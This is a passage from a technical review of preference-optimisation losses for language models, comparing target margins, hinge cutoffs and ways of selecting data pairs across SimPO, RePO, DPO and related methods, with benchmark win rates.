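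| Margin per token | SimPO, $\beta = 1$ | SimPO, $\beta = 3$ | SimPO, $\beta = 10$ | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues prove that SimPO turns into RePO as $\beta$ grows. A pair's weight goes to 1 if its margin is below the target, because $\beta(m - \Delta)$ goes to infinity, and to 0 if its margin is above the target, because $\beta(m - \Delta)$ goes to minus infinity. A pair exactly on target keeps a weight of one half, but this case has probability zero if margins vary continuously.

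SimPO's full gradient also contains a factor of $\beta$, which grows without limit. Wu and colleagues rely on the Adam optimiser to cancel it. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ gives the same result without any assumption about the optimiser:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta(m - \Delta)}\right) \;\to\; \max(0,\, m - \Delta).$$

The two sides never differ by more than $(\log 2)/\beta$, which is about 0.07 at $\beta = 10$, so SimPO at that setting is close to a hard cutoff. In Wu and colleagues' tests, SimPO improved steadily as $\beta$ rose from 1 to 10 at a fixed $m$, though it gained little beyond 5, and its results approached RePO's.

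They also prove that a hinge with a target of zero is the tightest convex lower bound on the ranking error, which is 1 for a misranked pair and 0 otherwise. This result is little help in choosing a target, because a policy that gives both responses the same score already has zero hinge loss and zero ranking error. In practice, a positive target works better.

Fan and colleagues describe SimPO's $\beta$ as a hidden filter. Without a target, and with the factor of $\beta$ included, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a gradient weight of 0.38 at $\beta = 5$ and 0.07 at $\beta = 10$. Over the same change in $\beta$, the weight of a misranked pair with a margin of −0.5 rises from 4.6 to 9.9. The ratio of the two weights, $e^{\beta/2}$, rises from 12 to 148. Raising $\beta$ therefore skips well-ranked pairs more thoroughly, but it also gives more influence to misranked ones, some of which may be mislabelled.

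This may explain why the best $\beta$ depends on the data. Fan and colleagues cite earlier DPO results in which raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on pairs whose two responses were similar in quality. The same change raised the win rate from 7% to 31% on pairs whose responses differed widely in quality.

Their own experiment varied SimPO's $\gamma$ when training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They conclude that $\gamma$ matters much more for pairs of similar quality. However, they used a different $\beta$ for each kind of data, so the same $\gamma$ stood for different targets per token:

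| Pairs | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Target per token | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar quality | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.2% |
| Similar quality | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 46.9% |
| Similar quality | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| Widely different | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 31.5% |
| Widely different | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 30.7% |
| Widely different | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 30.2% |

The collapse to 3.2% happened at a target of 3 nats per token, which requires the winner's tokens to be about 20 times as probable as the loser's. Nobody tried a target that high on the other pairs. The results fit a simpler explanation, that targets up to about 0.6 are safe on both kinds of data and 3 is far too high.

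### Sweeping the target from 0 to 1

Wu and colleagues trained RePO on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with target margins between 0 and 1. As the target increased, the mean margin over the training pairs rose, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Targets between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best, and the researchers suggest 0.5 as a default. Gemma's win rate before length correction peaked at a target of 0.6 and dropped sharply at 0.8.

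The paper's explanation of this hump is confusing because it associates small targets with "under-filtering", when a smaller target skips more pairs. At $m = 0$, training skips every pair whose winner already leads, however narrowly, and the policy learns too little. At $m = 1$, training skips very few pairs and keeps widening margins that are already large enough, so over-optimisation explains only the decline at large targets.

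With a target of 0.4, the share of skipped pairs changed as follows over a run of 467 steps:

| Step | Pairs above the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 200 | 48% |
| 400 | 58% |

The share of pairs skipped rose most between steps 100 and 200, then went from 48% to 58% over the next 200 steps. Linear interpolation between these readings gives an average of roughly 40% of pairs skipped over the whole run.

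The run made a single pass through the data, so the policy never trained on the pairs that RePO skipped. Their margins had already reached the target through updates on other pairs, and they had no later chance to become active. A run that skipped the same share of pairs at random would show how much the choice of pairs matters.

Wu and colleagues also plotted win rates against the mean margin in each batch. The points followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, with the mean margin in place of the square root of the KL divergence. In the first version of the paper, Wu and colleagues suggest that the mean margin could replace KL divergence as a simpler measure of over-optimisation. It takes almost no extra computation, since training already computes the margins. But no margin can show whether probability is moving to responses outside the data.

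Lowering the target during training worked better than keeping it fixed. On Llama 3 8B, a schedule from 1.0 down to 0.2 improved the win rate, while schedules from 1.0 to 0.8 and from 0 to 0.2 did worse. With a falling target, training uses nearly every pair at first and skips more as margins grow. Wu and colleagues compared ten schedules on the benchmark itself, so the best schedule's lead may be partly due to chance.

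### How much of the gain comes from skipping

RePO's main results do not isolate the effect of skipping. On the first of two preference datasets for Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 26.9% for SLiC-HF, 40.2% for DPO, 43.8% for SimPO and 46.7% for RePO. SLiC-HF scored far below DPO and RePO scored above it, although both use a hinge loss.

SLiC-HF's extra likelihood term does not explain why it did worse than RePO. Wu and colleagues varied the term's weight on the second dataset, which a stronger reward model had labelled. SLiC-HF's win rate was 27.8% at the highest weight and 34.1% without the term, still below RePO's 57.7% on the same data. The remaining differences are the division by length and the size of the target. SLiC-HF's targets ranged from 0.1 to 2 nats for a whole response, and even 2 nats is only 0.01 per token over 200 tokens. Its hinge loss therefore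 stops training on a pair soon after the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one.

Adding a cutoff to DPO is a cleaner test because the margin stays the same. The cutoff raised the win rate from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama 3 and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma 2. Wu and colleagues separated the target from the cutoff for Llama 3. The table includes Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 demanding prompts that also uses a GPT-4 model as judge.

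| Loss on DPO's margin | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| logistic, no target (DPO) | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| hinge, target of zero | 26.9% | 26.2% |
| logistic, positive target | 50.0% | 36.8% |
| hinge, positive target | 50.3% | 38.2% |
| RePO++, positive target | 50.8% | 37.2% |

A soft target without a cutoff brought 1.8 of the 2.1 points that the hinge gained on AlpacaEval 2. A positive target increases the logistic loss's gradient weight on every pair. At an implicit margin of 3 relative to the reference model, for example, a target of 1 raises the weight from 0.05 to 0.12. If the larger weights helped, the DPO baseline may have trained too little, and over-optimisation can't have been its main problem. The hinge made more difference on Arena-Hard, where the soft target gained 1.6 points and the hinge added another 1.4.

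The hinge with a target of zero was bound to fail because DPO's margin starts at zero for every pair. Every pair therefore already meets the target, which leaves almost no training signal, and the result is close to that of the starting model. This starting point is enough to explain the failure, though Wu and colleagues attribute it to the reference model being an unreliable source of targets.

RePO++ combines the cutoff with SimPO's soft weight:

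$$-\log \sigma\big(-\max(0,\; \beta(m - \Delta))\big).$$

When a pair's margin $\Delta$ is below the target $m$, the pair's weight is $\sigma(\beta(m - \Delta))$, so misranked pairs count for more than pairs that have nearly reached the target. The weight falls to one half as the margin reaches the target, then drops to zero. Wu and colleagues introduced this weighting because plain RePO weights all unsatisfied pairs equally. For DPO, the same formula uses the margin relative to the reference model.

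The added weighting did not consistently improve on the plain cutoff. On AlpacaEval 2, RePO++ did slightly better in two of four comparisons and worse in the other two. Its largest improvement was on Arena-Hard with Gemma 2, where DPO scored 58.8%, the plain cutoff 64.2% and RePO++ 65.7%.

Differences of one or two points deserve caution. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports standard errors of about 1.2 to 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. Baselines also vary between papers. For DPO on Llama 3 8B with similarly built data, Sun, Wu and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 46.8%, Wu and colleagues 48.2%, and Fan and colleagues 51.9%. That spread is wider than the gain from the cutoff on this model. The win rates also measure a language model's preferences rather than a gold reward, so a policy can raise them by exploiting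 the judge's biases.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems with checkable answers, the Llama 3 starting model scored 68.7%. After training on the first dataset, DPO fell to 49.8% and SimPO to 50.7%, but RePO still scored 66.5%. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that RePO preserves something that DPO and SimPO damage. SLiC-HF also kept 66.6%, so the benefit may come from the hinge that both losses use. After training on the second dataset, all three improved on the starting model, with DPO rising to 73.0%, SimPO to 71.3% and RePO only to 69.4%.

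### Targets that pull a pair back

IPO and soft labels also give a pair a finite target, but their losses rise again beyond it. In the form that Wu and colleagues tested, IPO's loss is

$$\big(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - 1/(2\tau)\big)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is again the log ratio to the reference model and $\tau$ sets the target. A $\tau$ of 0.1 gives a target of 5 nats for the whole response, and 0.01 gives 50. Every pair gets the same target. Its win rates on Llama 3 8B were 35.9% and 40.6% on the two datasets, below DPO's on both. (How far IPO's policies drift is a separate matter, for the comparison of losses.)

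Soft labels treat a recorded preference as probably right instead of certain. Sun and colleagues write the smoothed loss as a mixture of DPO's loss for the recorded label and for the reversed one. With $\varepsilon$ as the assumed chance that the label is wrong, the loss for one pair is

$$-(1 - \varepsilon)\log \sigma(z) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-z),$$

where $z$ is the implicit margin relative to the reference model. As for a pair with divided labels, the minimum lies where $\sigma(z) = 1 - \varepsilon$, so the target is

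$$z = \ln\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The optimal margin is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for a 90% label, 4.6 for a 99% label and infinite for a fully certain label. The force on a pair with margin $z$ is $(1 - \varepsilon) - \sigma(z)$, where $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for a 90% label. For that label, the force is 0.40 at the start, 0.17 at $z = 1$ and −0.09 at $z = 5$, where it weakly pulls the margin back towards the optimum. This backward pull never exceeds $\varepsilon$, whereas IPO's pull grows with the distance from its target.

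A finite target can still be far from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the 90% label allows the log-odds to change by 22 nats, which turns even odds into about 3.5 billion to 1. With $\beta = 1$, even odds become 9 to 1. In Sun and colleagues' tests on four models, the method they describe with this loss scored 0.4 to 1.8 points above DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

Pulling margins back down to the target can also greatly reduce the win rate. Fan and colleagues compared versions of their loss on Llama 3 8B. The version that almost stops training above the target reached a win rate of 57.5%, and a strict cutoff reached 57.2%. When the squared loss was allowed to pull margins back down, the win rate was only 21.7%, below the starting model's 24.0%. They explain that the pull lowers the winner's likelihood and raises the loser's. IPO also pulls margins back but without such a drop, so the danger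 may be specific to their reference-free margin.

### Setting the target from the starting model

Fan and colleagues choose their target from the margins that pairs have before training. To make it comparable across datasets, they divide each margin by the size of the two average log-probabilities added together:

$$\frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|},$$

where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are again the average log-probabilities per token. The result always lies between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ cancels out. Suppose one pair has averages of −1.0 and −1.5 and another has −0.2 and −0.3. Both have a ratio of 0.2. RePO's margin is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so a target of 0.4 would skip the first pair and train on the second.

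The loss squares the shortfall from the target $\xi$, so a pair's gradient shrinks steadily as the pair approaches the target. A small gradient remains above the target, but it has little effect.

Fan and colleagues compute the ratio for every pair under the starting model. If a strong reward model built the dataset, they set $\xi$ at the 95th percentile of these ratios, so training initially skips about 5% of pairs. They reason that a strong reward model can tell apart responses of similar quality, and that pushing such pairs too far would encourage overfitting. For data from a weaker reward model, they use the 99.9th percentile.

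The resulting targets differ greatly. For Llama 3 8B, $\xi$ was 0.35 on the data from the stronger reward model, which requires the loser's average log-probability to be about 2.1 times as far below zero as the winner's. On the other dataset, $\xi$ was 0.9, which requires a factor of 19. If the winner averages −0.5 per token, the loser has to fall to −9.5, and few pairs are likely to reach that. The method scored 47.1% on that dataset, against 43.8% for SimPO, but skipping is unlikely to have contributed much.

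Changing the percentile had little effect. On the data from the stronger reward model, the 90th, 92nd and 95th percentiles gave win rates of 56.4%, 57.2% and 57.5%. With Mistral 7B, moving from the 97th to the 99.9th raised the win rate from 32.4% to 33.2%. The highest target did best in both tests, so an even higher one might have done better. RePO's target of 0.4 came from a quite different procedure, but nearly every pair also started below it, with only 0.5% exceeding it before training.

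### A different target for each pair

In one sense, reference-based methods already give every pair its own target. DPO compares the policy's gap in log-probability with the reference model's gap, so the starting gap acts as the target. In the invented pair from the beginning, that target is −10, so DPO can meet it while the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher log-probability. This is one reason SimPO and RePO use a separate target that is the same for all pairs.

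Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that a shared target makes training push too hard on pairs that the model already ranks well. They adapt the target to the current batch, using SimPO's per-token margin multiplied by $\beta$. If $r$ is this margin for one pair, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the batch's mean and standard deviation, they compute

$$g = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\mu - r}{s}\,\mu\right).$$

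The target is zero if $g = 0$ and $\beta e^{g}$ otherwise. When the mean is positive, pairs above it have a target of zero and pairs below it have a target greater than $\beta$.

The target changes sharply between pairs just above the batch mean and pairs just below it. With $\beta = 3$, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a pair with $r = 1.1$ has a target of zero and a gradient weight of 0.25, while a pair with $r = 0.9$ has a target of 3.3 and a weight of 0.92. Neither is skipped, because the loss is still logistic. The dividing line also rises with the batch mean, so training always has some pairs below it. If the batch mean is negative, the formula gives the positive targets to the pairs above the mean, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

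Deng and colleagues found that AMaPO beat SimPO by 1.4 to 4.4 points across four models on AlpacaEval 2, which measures chat quality. It gained 0.6 to 1.7 points on average on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two responses a higher likelihood. The hardest cases in RM-Bench pair a better answer with a worse one written in a more appealing style. At best, a model trained with AMaPO gave the better answer the higher likelihood in only 25.4% of these pairs.

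The ablation by Deng and colleagues does not support the claim that every part of the method is needed. Removing the zero target for well-ranked pairs lowered the win rate from 26.3% to 22.3% for a Llama 3 model with only basic instruction training, but raised it from 46.1% to 48.6% for the fully instruction-tuned model. The second model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, did fall from 7.2 to 6.7.

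Sun and colleagues do the reverse in γ-PO. They give larger targets to pairs that the policy already separates widely and smaller ones to pairs with narrow margins, because they take a narrow margin as a sign of a doubtful label. They set the targets by minimising the logistic loss over them. Lowering a target reduces this loss most for pairs with narrow margins. A penalty for departing from equal targets stops the targets from shrinking without limit. The extra calculation lengthened training by less than 1%.

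This method also improved on SimPO, by 1.1 to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 across four models. Sun and colleagues then reversed some of the labels at random when training Mistral 7B:

| Labels reversed | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| 10% | 26.2% | 28.2% |
| 20% | 24.5% | 25.9% |

γ-PO stayed ahead throughout, but it lost 5.3 points to the reversed labels and SimPO lost 4.8. The result shows a better method overall more clearly than it shows resistance to wrong labels.

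The two methods are based on opposite interpretations of a narrow implicit margin. It may mean that the pair is hard and the policy has yet to learn it, or that the responses are about equally good and the label is nearly random. The margin alone can't distinguish these cases, but repeated labels could, as could an explicit margin from a reliable reward model. Since both methods beat a fixed target on the same benchmark, a higher win rate is weak evidence for either explanation.

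### Signs that a target is too large or too small

A developer can check a target before training by computing the margins under the starting model. If the margin is reference-free and a large share of pairs already meets the target, the target is probably too small. This check is useless for a margin relative to the reference model, because every pair's margin starts at zero. The developer can instead convert the target into nats and into a change per token for responses of typical length.

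During training, the share of skipped pairs is the most direct reading. In RePO's run it rose from almost nothing to more than half. Other signs have to be read together:

| What to watch | Target too small | Target too large |
|---|---|---|
| Share of skipped pairs | high from the first steps, or soon close to 100% | close to zero until the end |
| Mean margin on training pairs | levels off early | keeps rising after quality has peaked |
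| Benchmark results | stay near the starting model's | rise, then fall |
| Winners' likelihood | barely changes | may keep falling |

Some fall in the likelihood of winning responses is normal, as Rafailov and colleagues showed for DPO. It is a warning sign when the policy's own answers get worse too. Deng and colleagues saw both when they raised $\beta$, which also raises AMaPO's targets. Ranking accuracy and win rate peaked around $\beta = 3$ and then declined, while the most common likelihood among winning responses kept falling.

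The margin itself can also be faulty even when 50% of pairs are skipped. If most of the skipped pairs have short winners, the loss may be measuring length, as SLiC-HF's total log-probability does. Comparing the lengths of skipped and active pairs would reveal this problem, which changing the target would not fix.

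## Selecting pairs before training starts

Developers can also skip pairs before training, by scoring every pair once and discarding part of the dataset. Studies disagree about which pairs to discard. One drops pairs on which the starting model already strongly favours either response, and another keeps exactly those pairs. They disagree partly because "margin" refers to several different quantities. The studies also judged success differently. Four of the five below report how highly a language model rated the trained policy's answers, and only one tested which abilities the policy had lost.

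### One decision for the whole run

A filter is applied once, before training, whereas a hinge loss checks each pair's margin at every step. Suppose both use RePO's reference-free, per-token margin and a target of 0.4. The filter removes a pair that starts at 0.6, so the pair stays out of training even if updates on other pairs lower its margin to 0.1. A hinge loss would start training on it at that point. The filter keeps a pair that starts at 0.2, and DPO on the filtered dataset continues to train on it even after other updates raise its margin to 0.7.

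These changes can affect most of a dataset. In the RePO run described earlier, only 0.5% of pairs exceeded the target before training, compared with 58% at step 400. A filter applied before training with the same target would have removed only that 0.5%. Filters that discard half the data or more therefore do more than apply the same rule earlier.

A filter does save more computation, because a discarded pair needs no forward pass during training. It can also distinguish pairs that DPO initially treats alike. Several filters do this with the reference gap:

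$$g = a_w^{\text{ref}} - a_l^{\text{ref}},$$

where $a_w^{\text{ref}}$ and $a_l^{\text{ref}}$ are the winner's and the loser's average log-probability per token under the reference model. RePO's margin has the same value before the first update.

### Opposite uses of the reference gap

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, treat a large reference gap as a risk. The alignment tax is the loss of general abilities during preference training. Their score for a pair is

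$$\text{risk} = \alpha \max(0, -g) + (1 - \alpha)\max(0, g).$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the value used for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a gap of 0.8 favouring the winner gives a risk of 0.6, and the same gap favouring the loser gives a risk of 0.2.

To test the score, they sorted HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, into five equal groups by risk. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each group. The table shows the average points lost on five benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and maths. It also shows the rise in preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the winner has the higher total log-probability.

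| Fifth of the data | Benchmark points lost | Accuracy gained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 |
| second | 0.37 | 3.46 |
| third | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 |
| highest risk | 3.48 | 1.75 |

The groups are the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Most of the damage comes from the riskiest fifth of pairs, and the model also learned least about the preferences from that group. This supports removing the riskiest pairs but gives little reason to discard those in the middle of the range.

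Kim and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their measurement. They argue that a large positive gap leaves the model nothing new to learn, while a large negative gap forces it to reverse what it has learned. But DPO rewards the same change relative to the reference model whatever the pair's initial gap. Response length may also contribute, because an average over a few tokens can easily be extreme. The riskiest group may therefore contain many short responses, for which DPO's loss allows abrupt changes. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations or test positive and negative gaps separately.

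Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, use the same gap in the opposite way, keeping a pair only if $|g|$ reaches a threshold. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses, pairs with larger reference gaps also had larger explicit margins on average. The direction of the gap did not matter, so a model could help identify clear comparisons even when it favoured the wrong response.

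GPT-4 graded the answers of three DPO-trained models out of 10 on MT-Bench. Mistral 7B scored 6.96 after training on all pairs, 7.13 with 70% of them and 6.99 with 21%. Of the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, one beat its full-dataset score by 0.40 points with 31% of the pairs and the other by 0.14 points with 57%, but the paper's table and text disagree on which was which. Gains on coding, maths and reasoning questions were larger, at 0.4 to 0.98 points. The comparison has no random subset of the same size, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data. It also has no measure of drift.

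Both studies could be right about the outcomes they measured, since training on a clear comparison can raise a judge's score and still damage other abilities. But this doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the riskiest group in the work by Kim and colleagues also gained the least preference accuracy, and Diwan and colleagues saw their largest gains on technical tasks. The starting models may also matter. Kim and colleagues began with finished instruction-tuned models, which had strong maths and coding skills to lose. Diwan and colleagues began with models that had only basic instruction training, so preference training may still have been bringing such skills out.

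### Selecting by explicit margin

Filters based on an explicit margin score pairs by how clearly a judge separates the two responses, regardless of the policy's own probabilities. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the difference between the two responses' ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each part. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the rating gaps narrowed.

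In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) combine an explicit margin with a different implicit margin. They train a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The implicit margin is how far this training moves the model towards each winner in the whole dataset, measured against the reference model using total log-probabilities. A large margin means that learning from other pairs also moved the small model towards this winner. The reference gap, by contrast, measures what a model favoured before any preference training.

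Their method, BeeS, turns each margin into a rough probability that the label is right, then combines the two:

$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)}.$$

Two values of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.5, so a very low value from one source can remove a pair. The table shows the share of comparisons that Llama-3.2-3B won after training on 2,000 pairs, with GPT-4 as judge.

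| Pairs used | TL;DR (summaries) | UltraFeedback (chat) |
|---|---|---|
| random | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| largest explicit margins | 66.3% | 91.2% |
| explicit margins near zero | 42.0% | 73.3% |
| largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 89.8% |
| implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 77.1% |
| most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| all pairs in the dataset | 36.8% | 81.0% |

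Selecting pairs with large explicit margins worked better than random selection on both tasks, but selecting pairs with large implicit margins helped only with chat. Training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins seriously hurt results on both tasks. A filter that keeps pairs with large absolute implicit margins would mix some of the best chat data with some of the worst. This doesn't show that the filter Diwan and colleagues used fails, because it uses the absolute value of the reference gap instead.

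BeeS also worked on larger models. Training Llama 3 8B on the 10% of UltraFeedback that BeeS selected gave a length-controlled win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.3% for training on every pair. For the instruction-tuned version, the win rates were 30.0% and 28.6%. A random 10% gave only 12.3% and 22.7% on the two models, so the choice of pairs affected win rates, but these results don't measure drift.

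BeeS and skipping during training can both help, although they seem to contradict each other. BeeS keeps pairs whose margins a model can raise by learning from other pairs, and a hinge loss soon skips such pairs. But BeeS is used to select the pairs to train on, while a hinge loss stops training on a pair once its margin is large enough. The pairs that BeeS keeps may be largely redundant with one another, which would explain why a tenth of them is enough.

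### A supervised loss for close pairs

Pairs with small explicit margins may still contain good answers, so Pang and colleagues keep them in MixDPO but change the loss. They first apply DPO to the clear pairs, from the widest rating gap to the narrowest. They then train on pairs with a gap below 0.5 using a supervised loss, which raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and ignores the rejected one. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data, had a gap below 0.5.

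For Llama 3 8B, MixDPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (14.4% vs. 9.4%) but a lower win rate on Arena-Hard (16.6% vs. 20.4%). For Mistral 7B, MixDPO was also higher on AlpacaEval 2 (7.7% vs. 5.1%) and about the same as DPO on Arena-Hard (10.2% vs. 10.0%). The judge was GPT-4.1, so these percentages are not comparable with those from studies that used an older judge.

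In a separate comparison that isolated the supervised stage, continuing with the supervised loss after the same DPO training gave a better length-controlled win rate than stopping and discarding the close pairs. But when the threshold was raised to 1.5, half of the dataset received the supervised loss, and the win rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as the starting model's 3.7%. The evidence therefore supports using MixDPO's supervised loss only on the closest pairs, and it consists of judges' ratings, not measurements of drift. The supervised loss also has no target margin, so no pair ever counts as satisfied under it.

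### The gap between the two margins

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, argue that neither margin is enough alone. At DPO's ideal solution, a pair's implicit margin equals its explicit margin, so the difference between them estimates how much the policy still has to learn. They rank pairs by

$$M = \frac{|r_w - r_l|}{s_r} - \alpha\,\frac{|g|}{s_g},$$

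where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. The divisors $s_r$ and $s_g$ are the standard deviations of the two absolute margins over the dataset, and put them on a common scale. Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of the implicit margin, and $g$ is the per-token gap under the current model, which equals the reference gap before training.

The absolute value of $g$ guards against mistakes by the reward model. In one of their examples, before this rescaling, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model scored the right one 5.5 points higher. A signed difference of $6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7$ would place this pair among the most valuable. With absolute values the score is 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. However, the filter also rejects pairs on which the reward model is right and the policy has most to learn.

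They tested the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, using UltraFeedback prompts, responses sampled from the models themselves and reward-model labels. Training with SimPO on the top 40% of pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points respectively on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. Selecting pairs by the score also worked better than selecting by either margin alone. They report only win rates for the trained models, so the experiment shows that the score makes better use of a fixed amount of data, but not that it reduces drift.

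Huang and colleagues also found that selecting pairs with small reference gaps could improve results, while Diwan and colleagues got better results with large ones. These findings conflict, since both studies used the same margin and the same type of outcome. However, their datasets and losses differed. SimPO trains on the per-token gap, so a pair that already has a large positive gap changes the model little, whereas DPO's margin starts at zero for every pair. The difference in losses may explain part of the conflict, but no experiment has compared the two filters on the same data with both losses.

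A theorem in the same paper shows that choosing the pair with the largest remaining difference can halve the number of training steps. The theorem assumes that the true rewards are known, that each response has its own parameter and that the pair is chosen again at every step, so it provides no guarantee for a filter applied once. In experiments with several rounds of training, Huang and colleagues generated new pairs each round and scored them with the latest policy, which lets the selection follow some of the changes in the policy.

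### Four pairs under the competing rules

Four invented pairs show where the rules disagree. Each has an explicit margin, taken from ratings, and a reference gap in the winner's favour.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Reference gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 (large) | 1.2 (large) |
| B | 3.0 (large) | 0.1 (small) |
| C | 0.3 (small) | 1.2 (large) |
| D | 0.3 (small) | 0.1 (small) |

Suppose that each filter keeps two pairs. The score that Huang and colleagues propose uses two standard deviations, which are 1.35 and 0.55 over the four pairs. With $\alpha = 2.5$, the value they used for two of their three datasets, pair A scores $3/1.35 - 2.5 \times 1.2/0.55 \approx -3.2$. The other three pairs score 1.8, −5.2 and −0.2.

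| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reference-gap risk (Kim and colleagues) | drop | keep | drop | keep |
| Large reference gap (Diwan and colleagues) | keep | drop | keep | drop |
| Large explicit margin | keep | keep | drop | drop |
| Explicit minus implicit, $\alpha = 2.5$ (Huang and colleagues) | drop | keep | drop | keep |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 (Pang and colleagues) | DPO | DPO | supervised | supervised |
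| RePO at the first step, target 0.4 | skip | train | skip | train |

BeeS is missing because its implicit margin comes from a trained model, and the reference gap can't supply it.

Every rule except the one from Diwan and colleagues uses pair B for preference training. The responses in B differ clearly according to the judge, but the model does not yet separate them. Whether a rule selects A or D depends on which margin it weights more heavily. In the score from Huang and colleagues, $\alpha$ sets this weighting. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the score keeps A and B. At 1, A and D tie. At 2.5, the implicit margin dominates and the score keeps the same pairs as the risk score, although one method is meant to improve chat and the other to preserve abilities.

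Now suppose the model favours pair A's loser by 1.2. The risk score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 but is still above the 0.075 of B and D, so the pair remains outside the top two. The scores based on absolute gaps do not change. RePO, which previously skipped the pair, now trains on it until its margin has risen by 1.6 nats per token. A filter that uses absolute gaps cannot distinguish a pair already satisfied from one badly misranked.

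### Win rates and retained abilities

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the trade-off. They compared several filters on HH-RLHF, each keeping 5% of the pairs. Their complete method, BALIGN, adds two terms to the reference-gap risk, one penalising a large difference in length between the responses and the other penalising wording that resembles the general benchmarks. They also tested BeeS and Selective DPO, which keeps the pairs on which separately trained DPO models have the lowest loss. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

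| Pairs used | Helpfulness: points lost | Helpfulness: accuracy gained | Harmlessness: points lost | Harmlessness: accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 5.35 | 3.76 | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| BeeS | 3.54 | 4.36 | 3.00 | 9.37 |
| Selective DPO | 5.18 | 5.64 | 5.41 | 10.53 |
| BALIGN | 0.86 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Most of the protection came from using less data. Compared with training on every pair, BALIGN saved about 4.5 points on both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the dataset, while random selection alone saved 3.3 points on helpfulness and 4.3 on harmlessness. BALIGN's advantage over random selection was larger in preference accuracy.

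BeeS and Selective DPO improved accuracy more than random selection but lost more general ability. BeeS also lost more than random selection on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by smaller amounts. Deng and colleagues' theory offers a possible reason, which is that noisy labels hold a model's weights closer to zero and selecting pairs with large margins lets the weights grow again. They note that if every label agrees, the weights can keep growing, so training needs regularisation or early stopping. In their runs, pairs chosen by BeeS also produced the fastest growth in DPO's training margin. Clearer data can therefore raise the win rate and speed up drift in the same run.

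The comparison favours BALIGN somewhat, because Kim and colleagues tuned its settings on held-out parts of the same benchmarks. Lower benchmark scores are also an indirect sign of drift, and preference accuracy does not test the policy's own answers. Still, the results are a reason not to choose a filter by win rate alone. Deng and colleagues combined BeeS with SLiC's hinge loss, and the selected pairs again gave a higher win rate than the full dataset, but they did not test whether the hinge also reduced the loss of general abilities.

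## Hinge, squared and logistic losses compared in experiments

In the main controlled comparison of preference losses, policies trained with a hinge loss over-optimised about as much as those trained with DPO's logistic loss, even though the hinge loss skips satisfied pairs. Policies trained with the squared loss drifted less at the same $\beta$. When researchers tune $\beta$ separately for each loss, most of the differences in quality disappear.

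### Three losses on Reddit summaries

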